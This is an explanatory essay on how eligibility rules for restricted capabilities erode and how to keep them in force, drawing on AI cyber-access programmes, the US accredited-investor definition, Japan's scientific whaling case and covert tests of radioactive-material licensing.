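# How eligibility criteria for restricted capabilities erode, and how to keep them in force

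## What an access-restricted regime is and what counts as erosion

A restricted capability is a tool, material, power or AI function that only approved people or bodies may use. Governments restrict military equipment, radioactive sources and surveillance powers in this way, and since 2026 AI companies have restricted the models that are best at finding and exploiting software flaws. An access-restricted regime is the set of rules, checks and decisions that determine who may use a restricted capability.

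Over time, an access-restricted regime may come to admit people its founders would have turned away. This can be justified, for example because the capability has become safer or officials have learned to judge applicants better. Erosion is the widening of access without such a reason, when the risk has not fallen to match and nobody knows more about the applicants than before. Erosion and justified broadening look much alike from outside because both give more people access. Telling them apart requires knowing which part of the regime changed and why.

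### The parts of a regime

Suppose hospitals pay a twelve-person firm to break into their computer networks and report the weak points. The firm wants to use an AI model that can write working attack code. The model's developer withholds it from the general public. The ability to write such code is the restricted capability, and the developer is the gatekeeper, the agency or company that admits or refuses applicants. The eligibility criterion is the condition for admission, which here is that a firm's main business must be authorised security testing.

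The firm now has to show that it meets the criterion. Under self-attestation, it signs a statement saying so. Under verification, the developer checks evidence that the firm does not control, such as an entry in a public register. The developer can also rely on a certifier, an outside body that examines testing firms.

Real programmes mix these kinds of proof. Through its *Cyber Verification Program*, the AI company Anthropic relaxes its models' cyber safeguards for approved users. It asks a testing firm for one strong proof in the firm's own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof can instead submit a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, evidence that two or more of its testers hold certificates in offensive security, and a recent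 report, contract or client reference. The firm attests to its own internal security, including background checks.

An eligibility criterion is separate from the proof that an applicant meets it. A gatekeeper cannot directly observe a firm's "core work", so it relies on proof. If it once required a register entry and now accepts a screenshot, it admits a different group of firms even though the wording of the criterion has not changed.

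The last two parts are exceptions and renewal. An exception admits someone who does not meet the ordinary criterion, by waiver or exemption. OpenAI, for instance, reserves the offensive-testing tier of its cyber programme for approved organisations, but notes that some individuals may have access as an exception. Renewal covers what happens after admission. The gatekeeper may check again that a user still meets the criterion (re-verification). When the rule changes, the gatekeeper must also decide whether the change applies to existing users or whether they keep the old terms (grandfathering). OpenAI has done both. It gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to meet new account-security requirements or lose access, but it left an older cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, available only to customers who already had approval for it.

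### Four ways the admitted group can widen

Much of the vocabulary for slow changes in rules comes from political science, particularly the study of welfare states. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, asked how Americans could lose social protection over three decades while most of the statutes stayed the same. He pointed to three ways the boundary of a protected group can move. Legislators can rewrite the eligibility rules, administrators can apply the same rules differently, and the risks the rules address can change. Hacker studied shrinking protection, so applying his scheme to growing admission is an analogy, but it works well because an eligibility rule is vulnerable to the same three changes whichever way the boundary moves. Rules for restricted capabilities have a fourth vulnerability, because some people have a strong motive to gain access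 by deceit.

Rewriting is the most visible of the four. A legislature or company can keep a strict criterion unchanged and add another way to qualify, which Hacker calls "layering". The British House of Lords, for example, had a hereditary membership by the early nineteenth century. In 1958 a Conservative government added life peerages and kept the hereditary seats. Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* uses this case to show how modest reforms can add up to a fundamental change, which is also the reason to compare a criterion with its first version and not only with last year's.

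Stretching changes what people take a rule to cover without changing its text. Congress aimed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 at business trusts "in restraint of trade", but corporations then persuaded federal courts that workers who organised a union were restraining trade too. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) uses this episode to illustrate conversion, the redirection of a rule to purposes beyond its original intent. Mahoney and Thelen argue that institutions often change where doubts about interpretation and enforcement leave room to carry out an existing rule in a new way. In an access-restricted regime, that room comes from words like "qualified", "legitimate" or "equivalent experience", and from what a gatekeeper will accept as proof of them. A clause that allows exceptions can also stretch, when the gatekeeper routinely grants exceptions that the drafters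 meant for rare cases.

Criteria can also erode through what Hacker calls policy drift, in which the text and its reading stay the same while the world changes around them. Hacker and colleagues give the example of the US minimum wage, which does not rise with inflation and so loses value every year that Congress does not raise it. The same happens to an eligibility criterion that contains a fixed sum of money. If a regime admits companies with a turnover above five million dollars, and nobody adjusts the figure for thirty years, it will admit companies that are much smaller in real terms than those it admitted at the start.

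Drift can also happen when people rearrange their affairs to fit a rule's wording. Hacker's main example is a clause in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a 1974 US pension law, that exempted health plans financed directly by employers from state regulation. Hardly anyone noticed the clause at the time, when most plans ran through insurers. Corporations then hurried to set up exempt plans, and after that they only had to block any revision of the clause to stay outside state regulation. The exemption came to cover a large share of employer health plans without any change in its wording.

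Definitions of drift differ on whether it requires an intention. In 2004 Hacker wrote that drift could be wholly inadvertent, though he thought much of it was not. The later definition by Hacker and colleagues refers to rules that someone deliberately holds in place. The broader 2004 definition is more useful for a gatekeeper, because a forgotten threshold admits the wrong people just as surely as one that lobbyists have defended.

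Stretching and drift are easy to confuse because both leave the text of the rule unchanged. One way to separate them is to imagine today's applicant applying with the same papers on the day the rule took effect. If the gatekeeper would have refused, the reading has stretched. If the gatekeeper would have admitted the applicant even then, but such applicants were rare or less dangerous at the time, the regime has drifted. Growth in numbers differs from both. When more people complete the same demanding training, the group grows without admitting a broader range of people, though the gatekeeper may still worry about the total.

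Hacker also predicts which route change will take, based on how much discretion a policy leaves to the people who carry it out, how strong its supporters are, and how hard the political system makes formal amendment. Where discretion is wide and amendment is hard, he expects conversion. Where amendment is hard but the policy is tightly worded, drift is more likely. If new legislation is possible, opponents of a tightly worded policy will layer new rules on top of it. Open revision happens mostly where both the policy and the political system present few barriers to change. He drew this from one country's social policy, so it is only a hypothesis for export licences or AI models. Still, it implies a trade-off for anyone who drafts criteria, because precise wording prevents stretching but leaves the rule more exposed to drift.

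The last route is evasion. An applicant who does not meet the criterion gets in with a forged certificate, a borrowed identity or a false account of the intended use. Each such entry is a false admission, but it is not yet erosion. The line is where it was, and someone has crossed it. Evasion turns into erosion when the gatekeeper tolerates it or makes it regular. Suppose an agency learns that one in ten of its permit holders submitted a worthless certificate, and it neither withdraws the permits nor changes the check. The worthless certificate has then become a way to qualify, whatever the regulation may require. (How often weak checks actually lead to this is a causal question, and a harder one.)

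### Telling erosion from justified broadening

Broadening eligibility can be justified if the risk that comes with admission has fallen, the evidence about applicants has improved, or the responsible body has openly changed the purpose of the regime and given its reasons, as long as the broadening is in proportion to what changed. If nothing has changed except the pressure to let people in, the regime has eroded.

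A widening made under pressure is not necessarily wrong. Applicants who complain about a rule are sometimes right, and a good reason for changing it can accompany a noisy campaign. The test is whether that reason would still be good if the campaign had never happened.

The question about purpose is the most open to abuse. A company could announce that its aim is now "to support innovation", admit everyone and call that a reasoned change. For the reasons to count, the responsible body has to state the benefit it expects and the extra risk it accepts, specifically enough for someone else to dispute them. A change that passes the test may still be unwise, because the test only shows that a body with the authority to decide did so where the people who will bear the risk could see it.

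When eligibility drifts, there is no decision to examine, so the question is whether the reasons for the original criterion still support giving the current group access to the capability.

In an invented regime that illustrates the test, an agency controls a gas that kills rats in grain stores and can also kill people. It sells the gas only to pest controllers with two years of supervised practice.

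In one version, the manufacturer replaces the open canister with a sealed dispenser that shuts off when it detects a person nearby. Trials show that accidents almost stop and that users cannot extract the gas. The agency cuts the requirement to six months. This is justified broadening, even if the trade association had been asking for it for years, because the risk has fallen, the agency can say by how much, and the group has grown roughly in proportion.

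In another version, the canister stays as it was. The agency has a backlog, the trade association complains about it every month, and the staff begin to count classroom days as "supervised practice", though nobody has shown that people learn the same things in a classroom. The backlog shrinks, but the criterion has eroded by stretching, because the staff now apply the same text more loosely.

The case is harder if a neighbouring country starts selling the same gas to anyone, and the agency proposes to drop its training requirement because a person it refuses can drive across the border. On balance, dropping the requirement would still be erosion. If refusal no longer keeps the gas from anyone, it burdens honest firms without protecting anybody. But the border trip still takes effort, and the neighbour may tighten its law next year, or may cite the agency's own retreat as a reason not to.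 More important, the training requirement prevented accidents among honest users as well as keeping out would-be poisoners, and sales across the border weaken only the case for keeping poisoners out. An untrained pest controller is as likely to have an accident as before, and there will be more untrained controllers. The agency might have a fair case for dropping a requirement that only screened for malice, such as a police check, provided that it recorded the reason and restored the check if the neighbour changed course.

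### Erosion and function creep

Erosion is related to function creep, a better-known term, but it widens the group of users rather than the use. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase and that none had analysed it. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

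Suppose a city photographs number plates to collect a road toll. If the toll office starts using the same photographs to trace stolen cars, that is function creep, even though the same officials hold the data. If the city instead lets private parking companies search the photographs for unpaid tolls, the use is unchanged but more people have access. The two changes often occur together, because a new use attracts new people who want access, and a careful regime rules on each separately. Anthropic does this when it approves a security firm for work on the firm's own systems and requires another application before the firm may serve clients.

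Function creep differs from ordinary innovation, in Koops's account, because people fail to acknowledge the change as transformative and so do not have the discussion it calls for. The same concern underlies the erosion test's question about whether a change of purpose was open and reasoned. Koops also notes that "function creep" is a pejorative term. "Erosion" is too, which is a good reason to ask the four questions before using the word.

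### Errors in both directions

A regime can fail through false admissions, which give a dangerous capability to people who do not meet the criterion, and through wrong refusals, which deny it to people who do. A wrong refusal can leave the hospital's network untested or the grain store infested with rats. No check avoids both errors entirely. If 20 of 1,000 applicants do not qualify, a check that catches 90 per cent of those 20 but also turns away 5 per cent of the qualified applicants will make two false admissions and 49 wrong refusals. Whether that is a good result depends on what the two people wrongly admitted could do with the capability, which will differ between a rat poison and a weapon.

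AI companies acknowledge the trade-off. OpenAI concedes on its application form for organisations that its checks will not prevent all misuse, and presents them as the condition for opening riskier functions to a broader group of defenders. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block some permitted security work. A regime that never widened access would wrongly refuse more and more applicants as the capability became safer or the evidence about applicants improved.

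The two errors also differ in who notices them. A refused firm knows the same day and can complain. The harm from a false admission may come years later, or never, and may fall on people who have never heard of the regime. Gatekeepers therefore hear mostly from firms they have refused, so we should expect pressure to widen eligibility even where the strict rule is correct.

Running a regime involves a rough sequence of tasks, and erosion can begin at any stage. A gatekeeper first writes a criterion in words that will keep their meaning, then checks whether applicants meet it. If it can't check for itself, it has to choose certifiers and settle who pays them. It then has to deal with borderline applicants and requests for exceptions, and later with organised lobbying to widen the rule itself. After admitting people, the gatekeeper can measure whether the admitted group is changing and, if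 the criterion has eroded, limit or reverse the damage. Companies that restrict access to cyber-capable AI models now face the same tasks.

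## Writing a criterion that keeps its meaning

A drafter can state a condition for admission in five main ways. The developer of the attack-code model could admit firms with a turnover above a certain sum (a numerical threshold), people who hold a certain licence (professional status), people whose job is to test networks (function performed), anyone who wants the model for defence (stated purpose) or the firms on a list (named list). The choice determines what the gatekeeper can check when someone applies. It also affects how the criterion will change over the following decades, when few people remember why the drafter chose that form.

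### Five kinds of criterion

| Kind | What the gatekeeper can check | How applicants game it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | Accounts, tax returns, head counts | They move assets or pool them to land on the right side of the line | Inflation loosens a fixed sum of money every year |
| Professional status | An entry in a register, and whether it is in good standing | They take the easiest credential that counts | It follows the issuing body, which can make its exam easier |
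| Function performed | Contracts and duties, mostly with the employer's help | Employers retitle jobs or assign duties on paper | It adapts to new kinds of work, but job titles broaden |
| Stated purpose | Little at admission; later, conduct against the stated plan | They describe the use they want in the approved words | It widens as readings of the words loosen |
| Named list | Whether the applicant is the one on the list | They lobby for a place, or buy a listed firm | Newcomers stay out, and listed members stay in after they change |

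Many rules mix these kinds. One is the US definition of an accredited investor, a person or organisation that may buy securities sold without the usual public disclosures. For organisations, it long relied on a list of types, such as banks and insurance companies. The list had become too strict, and Indian tribes and sovereign wealth funds generally could not qualify because they were not on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, addressed this in *Accredited Investor Definition* (2020) by admitting any entity with more than $5 million in investments. It excluded entities formed for the specific purpose of buying the securities on offer, since people who did not qualify could otherwise pool their money in a new company and buy through it. However, the $5 million threshold is a fixed dollar amount, so it will become too loose over time.

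The same rule made "knowledgeable employees" of private funds eligible to invest in the fund they work for, but not in private offerings in general. People have less to gain from an inflated job title when it gives them access only where the job supplies the relevant knowledge.

According to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposal* (2026), the SEC assesses a professional credential by considering whether an industry body or accredited institution backs it, whether it reliably demonstrates an understanding of investing, and whether outsiders can verify who holds it. These questions help a drafter choose a credential, but the drafter must ask them again if the issuing body changes its exam.

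### The accredited investor

A company that sells securities in the United States must normally register the sale and publish information about its finances. It can avoid registration by selling to accredited investors, whom the SEC has described as financially sophisticated and able to bear a loss, and therefore not in need of the protection that registration provides. This rule mainly protects the investors it screens, whereas most restrictions on capabilities, such as a limit on attack code, protect third parties. The example is still useful here because few eligibility criteria have such a long numerical record.

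Under the two main tests the SEC set in 1982, an individual qualifies as an accredited investor with an annual income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million. The SEC has never raised either figure. Its staff estimated that 1.51 million households (1.81 per cent) qualified at the start and 24.3 million (18.5 per cent) in 2022, according to AltsWire's *SEC Staff Report Says Accredited Investor Population Has Grown 16x Since 1982*. The number grew sixteenfold because the share of households that qualified rose tenfold and the total number of American households also grew. The staff attributed the increase largely to the lack of any inflation adjustment, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why the Pool of Accredited Investors Keeps Growing* (2023).

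The US consumer price index averaged 96.5 in 1982 and stood at about 324 at the end of 2025, so prices had risen by a factor of about 3.36. Adjusted for that rise, the $200,000 income threshold would be roughly $670,000, and inflation during 2026 makes today's figure somewhat higher. The net-worth threshold would be about $3.4 million. Someone who earns $200,000 today has the purchasing power of someone who earned about $60,000 in 1982, less than a third of what the SEC then required.

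Inflation explains only part of the growth, because Americans also became richer in real terms. In 2020 the SEC estimated that 13.0 per cent of households qualified, and that 4.2 per cent would qualify if it raised the thresholds to match prices. The original share was 1.8 per cent, so the frozen thresholds seem to account for nearly four-fifths of the rise up to that point, though the comparison is rough because the net-worth test changed in between. The SEC projects that 31 per cent of households will qualify by 2032 if the thresholds stay as they are, according to Dorsey's *SEC Review of Accredited Investor Definition* (2023).

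Congress tightened the definition once, after the financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 took the value of a person's main home out of the net-worth calculation, and the SEC wrote the change into its rule in 2011. In a 2019 working paper that the SEC cites, Laura Lindsey and Luke Stein found that areas which lost more potential investors to the change had fewer new firms and less employment at small new firms. The Act left the dollar thresholds unchanged, so people's incomes and remaining assets kept rising towards them.

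The next change, in 2020, added people who hold one of three licences for selling securities or advising investors, whatever their wealth. This made at most about 691,000 people newly eligible, by the SEC's estimate, as many licence holders probably qualified already. The SEC received more than 200 separate comment letters on its proposals and approved them by three votes to two. By then, it estimated, inflation had made about 11 million households eligible without any comparable decision to admit them.

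Commenters asked the SEC to address inflation in the same rule, but it declined. Since then, the pressure has been to widen eligibility further. In February 2025 Mark Uyeda, then the SEC's acting chair, listed options that ranged from an inflation adjustment to a standardised test, according to Mondaq's *SEC Acting Chair Remarks On Private Capital-Raising*. In December 2025 the House of Representatives voted 302 to 123 for the INVEST Act, which would put licence and exam routes into statute, according to Mondaq's *The SEC's 45th Annual Small Business Forum Report* (2026).

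On September 30, 2026, the SEC asked for comment on an exam of about 75 multiple-choice questions, open to anyone aged 18 or over. Passing would give someone accredited investor status for ten years, as Mondaq's *SEC Advances "Responsible Retailization" Through A Potential Accredited Investor Exam* explains. The SEC is also considering granting the status to accountants, financial planners, chartered financial analysts and holders of additional securities licences. All of these routes would supplement the existing dollar tests. So far the SEC has only requested comment on them, and the income threshold remains $200,000.

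### Is the wider group an improvement?

In 2020 the SEC gave several reasons for leaving the thresholds unchanged. Information about companies was much easier to obtain than in 1982. The SEC did not consider an investor with $1 million less sophisticated than one with the same sum in 1982, even if less wealthy in real terms. Raising the thresholds would unfairly exclude people who had already invested, and cutting the pool from 13.0 to 4.2 per cent of households could make capital more expensive, especially for companies far from venture capital centres. No one had shown that fraud depended on the level of the thresholds. SEC staff counted 227 civil complaints from 2009 to 2019 involving companies and funds that had filed notices of unregistered offerings, compared with about 178,000 filers, though the SEC acknowledged that undetected misconduct cannot be counted.

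Others object to using wealth at all. According to Mayer Brown's *Proposed Expansions To The Accredited Investor Definition For Natural Persons* (2026), Paul Atkins, the current SEC chairman, has asked why the rule should exclude a finance professor who earns $100,000 while presuming that people who inherit money are better qualified. That is a good reason to test knowledge, but it doesn't justify admitting someone whose salary passed $200,000 because prices more than tripled.

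On the other side, the Investment Company Institute, a trade body for investment funds, told the SEC that changes in technology since 1982 did not make up for the protection lost through inflation. The Consumer Federation of America pointed to people who pass the net-worth test because of retirement savings they cannot afford to risk, according to Financial Planning's *SEC opens gates to accredited investor status*. The two commissioners who voted against the 2020 rule, Allison Herren Lee and Caroline Crenshaw, complained that the SEC could not say how many private offerings there were or how many investors would become eligible.

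Under the test for erosion, easier access to information is the change most likely to have reduced risk. Yet in the same document the SEC acknowledged that unregistered offerings disclose less, that their securities are harder to resell, and that small investors may be offered deals that better-informed investors have rejected. The SEC did not quantify the benefit of better information, so nobody can tell whether it is proportionate to a tenfold rise in the share of households that qualify.

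For applicants who qualify through the dollar thresholds, the evidence has not improved, since a tax return proves the same thing as in 1982. The purpose has not openly changed either. The definition was meant to cover both sophistication and the ability to bear a loss, but the SEC's argument about real wealth addressed only sophistication. The SEC still cared about losses, since it refused to admit clients of registered advisers partly because professional advice does not replace the ability to bear a loss. A household with a third of the original purchasing power can bear a smaller loss. The growth in eligibility that came from the frozen thresholds is therefore erosion by drift. In 2020 the SEC gave reasons for keeping the thresholds, but it denied that protection had meaningfully weakened and did not state how much extra risk it was accepting.

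The case for adding licences in 2020 is stronger. A licence in good standing is direct evidence of knowledge, and the group it added was small, so the change is a fair example of justified broadening as far as sophistication goes. An exam open to every adult would also provide evidence of knowledge, but not of the ability to bear a loss. If the SEC adopts the exam, the change will be reasoned only if the SEC explains what losses it expects the newly eligible investors to face and why it accepts them.

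Most people whom inflation made eligible to buy private securities seem never to have used that access. *Office of Investor Advocate Report Addresses Ownership of Private Market Securities* (Ervine, 2026) describes an SEC survey that found 12.6 per cent of individuals eligible, a figure that is not directly comparable with the household shares. Only 4.3 per cent of those eligible reported owning private securities. So did 1.1 per cent of those who were not eligible, some perhaps lawfully and some perhaps because they misunderstood the question. Such low use offers some reassurance about the harm the erosion has done, but it would offer less for a capability that lets a single bad user hurt thousands of people.

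### Scientific whaling

A criterion based on purpose has no number for inflation to erode, but it is only as reliable as the person who decides whether the purpose is genuine. Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets any member government permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it thinks fit. This whaling is exempt from the convention's other rules. A committee of scientists reviews proposed permits but can only comment on them, so a government that wants the whaling can approve it itself.

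The exemption became more valuable after the International Whaling Commission, the convention's governing body, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan lodged an objection, withdrew it in 1986 and began a research programme called JARPA the following season. The International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) records that the programme killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales over 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks, and had killed about 3,600 minke whales by the time of the judgment.

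Australia took Japan to the Court in 2010. Japan replied that the Court had no power to judge the character of the permits Japan granted, as ASIL's *Australia v. Japan* recounts. The judges disagreed and held that whether whaling is for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". Australia proposed defining research by four conditions: achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The Court neither adopted this definition nor offered a general one of its own. It asked a narrower question, whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The judges could answer this without deciding whether the aims were good science or what Japanese officials privately wanted.

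Japan's own research plans supplied much of the evidence. The second programme's minke target was about double that of JARPA's last years, although the two programmes' aims overlapped considerably. Japan had also launched the second programme before the scientific committee finished reviewing JARPA. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether other methods, such as taking tissue samples from live whales, could replace some of the killing.

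The catches also did not match the plan. The ships took 853 minke whales in the first season and 103 in 2012–13, and over seven seasons they took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan still kept its aims and targets, and maintained that it could obtain meaningful results from the smaller catch. The Court thought this suggested that the targets were larger than the research required. By then Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and neither related to the programme's objectives.

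The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits fell outside Article VIII, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. If the majority was right, JARPA II is a case of stretching. Judge Owada dissented, objecting to the majority's method of interpretation and its understanding of the convention's basic character. The ruling covered only JARPA II, so it did not stop Japan from issuing permits for a different programme.

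The Court also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the programme for scientific review. That review did not prevent the permits, because the reviewers had no power to refuse them. JARPA II ran for more than eight years before a body with that power ruled on it. When the interested party judges whether it meets a purpose criterion, the criterion therefore restrains very little until an outsider can overrule that party's reading.

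The Court's method also suggests a way to enforce such a criterion without an agreed definition of the purpose. The applicant states its aims, method and scale in advance, and someone else later compares the plan with what happened. For mixed motives, the Court added that selling the whale meat did not by itself disqualify a programme, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. This approach depends on a detailed plan. If Japan had not named sample sizes, the judges would have had much less to compare with the catch.

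### Drafting choices and their costs

The direct remedy for drift in a money threshold is indexation, which adjusts the figure automatically in line with prices. The SEC already indexes the threshold for a closely related test. Investment advisers may charge certain performance-based fees only to "qualified clients", and in 2026 the SEC raised the net-worth threshold for that status from $2.2 million to $2.7 million, according to Govly's *SEC Notice* (2026). The accredited-investor threshold stayed at $1 million. In *Remarks To Small Business Capital Formation Advisory Committee* (2023), Crenshaw had noted that many government thresholds rise automatically while this one remains at its early-1980s level.

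Under indexation, a person whose wealth stays the same can lose eligibility, so the drafter needs a rule for people already admitted. Indexation is also harder to introduce late. After four decades without it, a full correction would remove about two-thirds of the households that qualified in 2020, which is largely why the SEC refused to make one. An advisory committee on small business proposed, as a compromise, that the SEC keep the current figures and index them from now on. This would make the past erosion permanent but prevent most future erosion.

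A drafter can lose the benefit of an indexed threshold by borrowing a definition from another rule. In September 2026 the SEC proposed replacing the qualified-client wealth tests with the accredited-investor definition, as National Law Review's *Rethinking the 'Qualified Client' Standard* describes. The net-worth threshold would fall from $2.7 million, which is indexed, to $1 million, which is not. Anyone who passed a new exam would also qualify. Cross-references keep rules consistent and spare applicants a second set of paperwork, but any erosion in the borrowed definition spreads to every rule that uses it.

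Closed definitions, which list everything that counts and leave no room for "or equivalent", are harder to stretch. They also wrongly exclude some legitimate applicants, as the tribes and sovereign wealth funds found, and somebody has to amend them whenever a new kind of legitimate applicant appears. If amendments are slow, pressure to admit these applicants tends to lead to a catch-all clause. A closed definition works best where the gatekeeper can update the list quickly and in public, and where a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong admission. For a purpose like research, the whaling case suggests requiring a detailed plan instead, because an applicant can satisfy every item on a checklist and still ask for far more access than the work requires.

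Writing down the reason for each criterion takes little effort when the criterion is set. When critics said in 2020 that inflation had defeated the intention behind the wealth tests, the SEC answered that it was "not clear what specific factors" its predecessors had weighed in 1982. Without that record, the SEC cannot show that the present thresholds still serve the original aim, and the critics cannot show that $200,000 was the right figure to begin with. If the SEC had written in 1982, for instance, that the income test should admit only people who could lose a given sum without hardship, later officials could have checked the threshold against that aim. The drawback is that a stated reason binds officials. If the reason no longer applies, applicants can use it to demand the removal of the criterion, sometimes rightly.

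A set review date makes someone look at the criterion even when nobody is campaigning about it. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the SEC to review the accredited-investor definition every four years, and SEC (2023) lists reviews in 2015, 2019 and 2023. The reviews produced most of the figures that show the drift, but the thresholds did not move. The SEC only has to decide whether to change the definition, so it can comply by leaving it unchanged. Each review also gives organised applicants a fixed date to prepare for. A drafter can strengthen the review requirement by reversing the default, so that the threshold rises with prices unless the responsible body publishes a reason to hold it down. An expiry date is stronger still, because the permission itself lapses unless someone renews it.

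## Checking whether applicants qualify

Even a well-drafted criterion keeps unqualified applicants out only if the gatekeeper can tell who meets it. Proof helps only if these applicants would struggle to produce it, and some common forms of proof are much harder for them to produce than others.

### Five forms of proof

Self-attestation is the weakest check. If the developer of the attack-code model only asks a firm to sign a statement that it tests networks for a living, an unqualified firm can get access by lying. The signature still gives the developer grounds to withdraw access later, and it may expose the signer to prosecution.

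Submitted documents are somewhat stronger evidence. The firm sends a copy of its accreditation or a client contract, which a dishonest firm would have to forge or alter. With confirmation at source, the developer asks the accrediting body whether the firm holds the accreditation. A forged copy is then useless, and a dishonest firm would have to corrupt the body's records or deceive it into granting a genuine accreditation.

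A site visit is harder for a sham firm to pass, because the gatekeeper sends someone to inspect the premises and question the staff. The firm needs premises that look like a working business and people who can talk about the work.

Monitoring how people use a capability gives the strongest evidence, because it shows what they do and not only what they promised. A dishonest user would have to behave like an honest one for as long as the monitoring lasts. But monitoring starts after admission, so it cannot prevent harm from a single use, and the gatekeeper still needs other proof to decide whom to admit.

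This ranking assumes the gatekeeper carries out each check competently. A visit by an official who accepts whatever the applicant says is little better than self-attestation. Confirmation at source repeats any mistake the source has made, and relying on outside certifiers carries the same risk.

Rules sometimes treat strong and weak forms of proof as interchangeable. In the United States, a company that sells radioactive material must verify that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity in the order. The regulation (eCFR, *Transfer of byproduct material*) lets the seller do this by reading a copy of the licence, keeping the buyer's own written statement that it has one, or asking the regulator that issued it. When the seller can choose, the weakest acceptable proof becomes the standard for everyone. For larger and more dangerous quantities, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission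 (NRC) requires sellers to use its licence verification system or contact the issuing regulator, except in emergencies.

### Identity is not purpose

A company register can confirm that a firm exists and who its directors are, but not that it breaks into networks only with the owners' consent. A real company with bad intentions passes every identity check, and so does one that someone set up last month in order to apply.

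Purpose is harder to prove because it concerns what the applicant will do later. A gatekeeper has to infer it from things an honest applicant would already have, such as suitable premises, trained staff and clients. The gatekeeper then has to compare the applicant's conduct with its stated plan, as the judges did with Japanese whaling.

The NRC's guidance of late 2006 shows how easily the two kinds of proof become confused. It gave licence examiners 12 screening criteria for verifying that a new applicant would use radioactive material as intended. The suggested steps included searching the internet to see whether the applicant appeared to be a legitimate business that would need a licence, and asking a state agency whether the business was registered. Registration is evidence of identity, and an internet search shows mostly what an applicant has chosen to publish. Examiners who saw no reason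 for suspicion could also skip the suggested steps.

### How many unqualified applicants get through

The quality of an admitted group depends on who applies as well as on how good the check is. Let *q* be the share of applicants who are ineligible, *d* the share of ineligible applicants whom the gatekeeper catches, and *f* the share of eligible applicants whom it wrongly refuses. The ineligible share of those admitted is then

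q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction counts the ineligible applicants who get in, and the bottom counts everyone who gets in. For 1,000 applicants, three invented cases show how the result changes:

| Case | Ineligible applicants admitted | Eligible applicants admitted | Eligible applicants refused | Ineligible share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 5%, d = 60%, f = 10% | 20 | 855 | 95 | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
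| q = 20%, d = 60%, f = 10% | 80 | 720 | 80 | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| q = 20%, d = 95%, f = 20% | 10 | 640 | 160 | 10 of 650 (1.5%) |

In the middle case, the gatekeeper works exactly as before, but more ineligible people apply because they have learned that the check is easy to pass, so the ineligible share of those admitted more than quadruples. A regime can therefore deteriorate even if its rules and its staff's diligence don't change.

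Tightening the check, as in the last row, cuts false admissions from 80 to 10 but doubles wrong refusals from 80 to 160. Refusing more eligible applicants does not in itself improve the admitted group, so a procedure that burdens honest applicants is strict only if it also stops dishonest ones. If longer forms and slower queues made the gatekeeper in the middle case lose 20 per cent of eligible applicants while it still caught only 60 per cent of the others, the ineligible share of those admitted would rise from 10 to 11.1 per cent.

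Combining checks can help a great deal if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a document check catches 60 per cent of ineligible applicants, and a site visit catches 75 per cent of those who remain. Only 10 per cent of ineligible applicants then pass both. Two documents from the same applicant help less, since someone willing to forge a licence will also sign a false statement about it.

In practice the gatekeeper knows neither *q* nor *d*. It can count the applicants it refused, but it can't tell which of those it admitted were unqualified. It can learn about them by examining a sample of the people it admitted, or it can estimate *d* with a covert test, in which investigators apply under a false identity and see whether they get in.

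### When a false application pays

Ineligible people also decide whether to apply at all. Suppose that admission is worth *G* to such a person, that being caught costs *P*, and that preparing the application costs *c*. On average, a false application pays if

(1 − d)G > dP + c

If a false application takes almost nothing to prepare and the gatekeeper catches 60 per cent of them, the penalty has to exceed two-thirds of the gain to make applying unprofitable. If the gatekeeper catches 95 per cent, the penalty only has to exceed about a nineteenth of the gain.

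Unqualified applicants often risk nothing worse than a refusal. If the paperwork is also easy, it makes sense for them to apply, and to try again elsewhere if refused. Three independent attempts have a 78 per cent chance of at least one success if each check catches 60 per cent of unqualified applicants, and a 14 per cent chance if each catches 95 per cent. Gatekeepers can make repeated attempts harder by sharing records of refused and withdrawn applications.

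Penalties matter less when the applicant is planning an attack, because they may consider it worth any punishment a court could impose. The gatekeeper then has to rely on catching the applicant or on making the application hard to fake. A site visit does both, since the applicant needs premises to show.

### Covert tests of radioactive-material licensing

Hospitals, laboratories and construction companies use radioactive material in sealed devices. A terrorist could combine the same material with ordinary explosives to make a dirty bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses users in some states, and state regulators license them in the others, which the NRC calls agreement states. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities of this material into five categories, with category 1 the most dangerous. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies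 for Congress, has reported on three covert tests of the American controls.

GAO had already raised the problem in 2003, when it recommended that the NRC verify, by inspection or other means, that buyers would use sealed sources as intended before they could purchase any. The NRC agreed, and issued the screening guidance more than three years later. GAO's record cites that guidance and lists the recommendation as "implemented".

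The guidance was already in force when GAO ran its first test. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, told a Senate subcommittee that investigators had sent nearly identical applications from two bogus companies, one to the NRC and one to an agreement state. The NRC sent back a genuine licence about four weeks later without visiting the company. The investigators altered it to remove the limit on quantity, and two suppliers then agreed to ship enough material to reach category 3. In the agreement state, an examiner said she would inspect the company's office before granting a licence, and the investigators withdrew because there was no office. Two applications are a tiny sample, but the comparison is unusually clean because the main difference between the regulators was that the state always visited new applicants, while the NRC treated a visit as optional.

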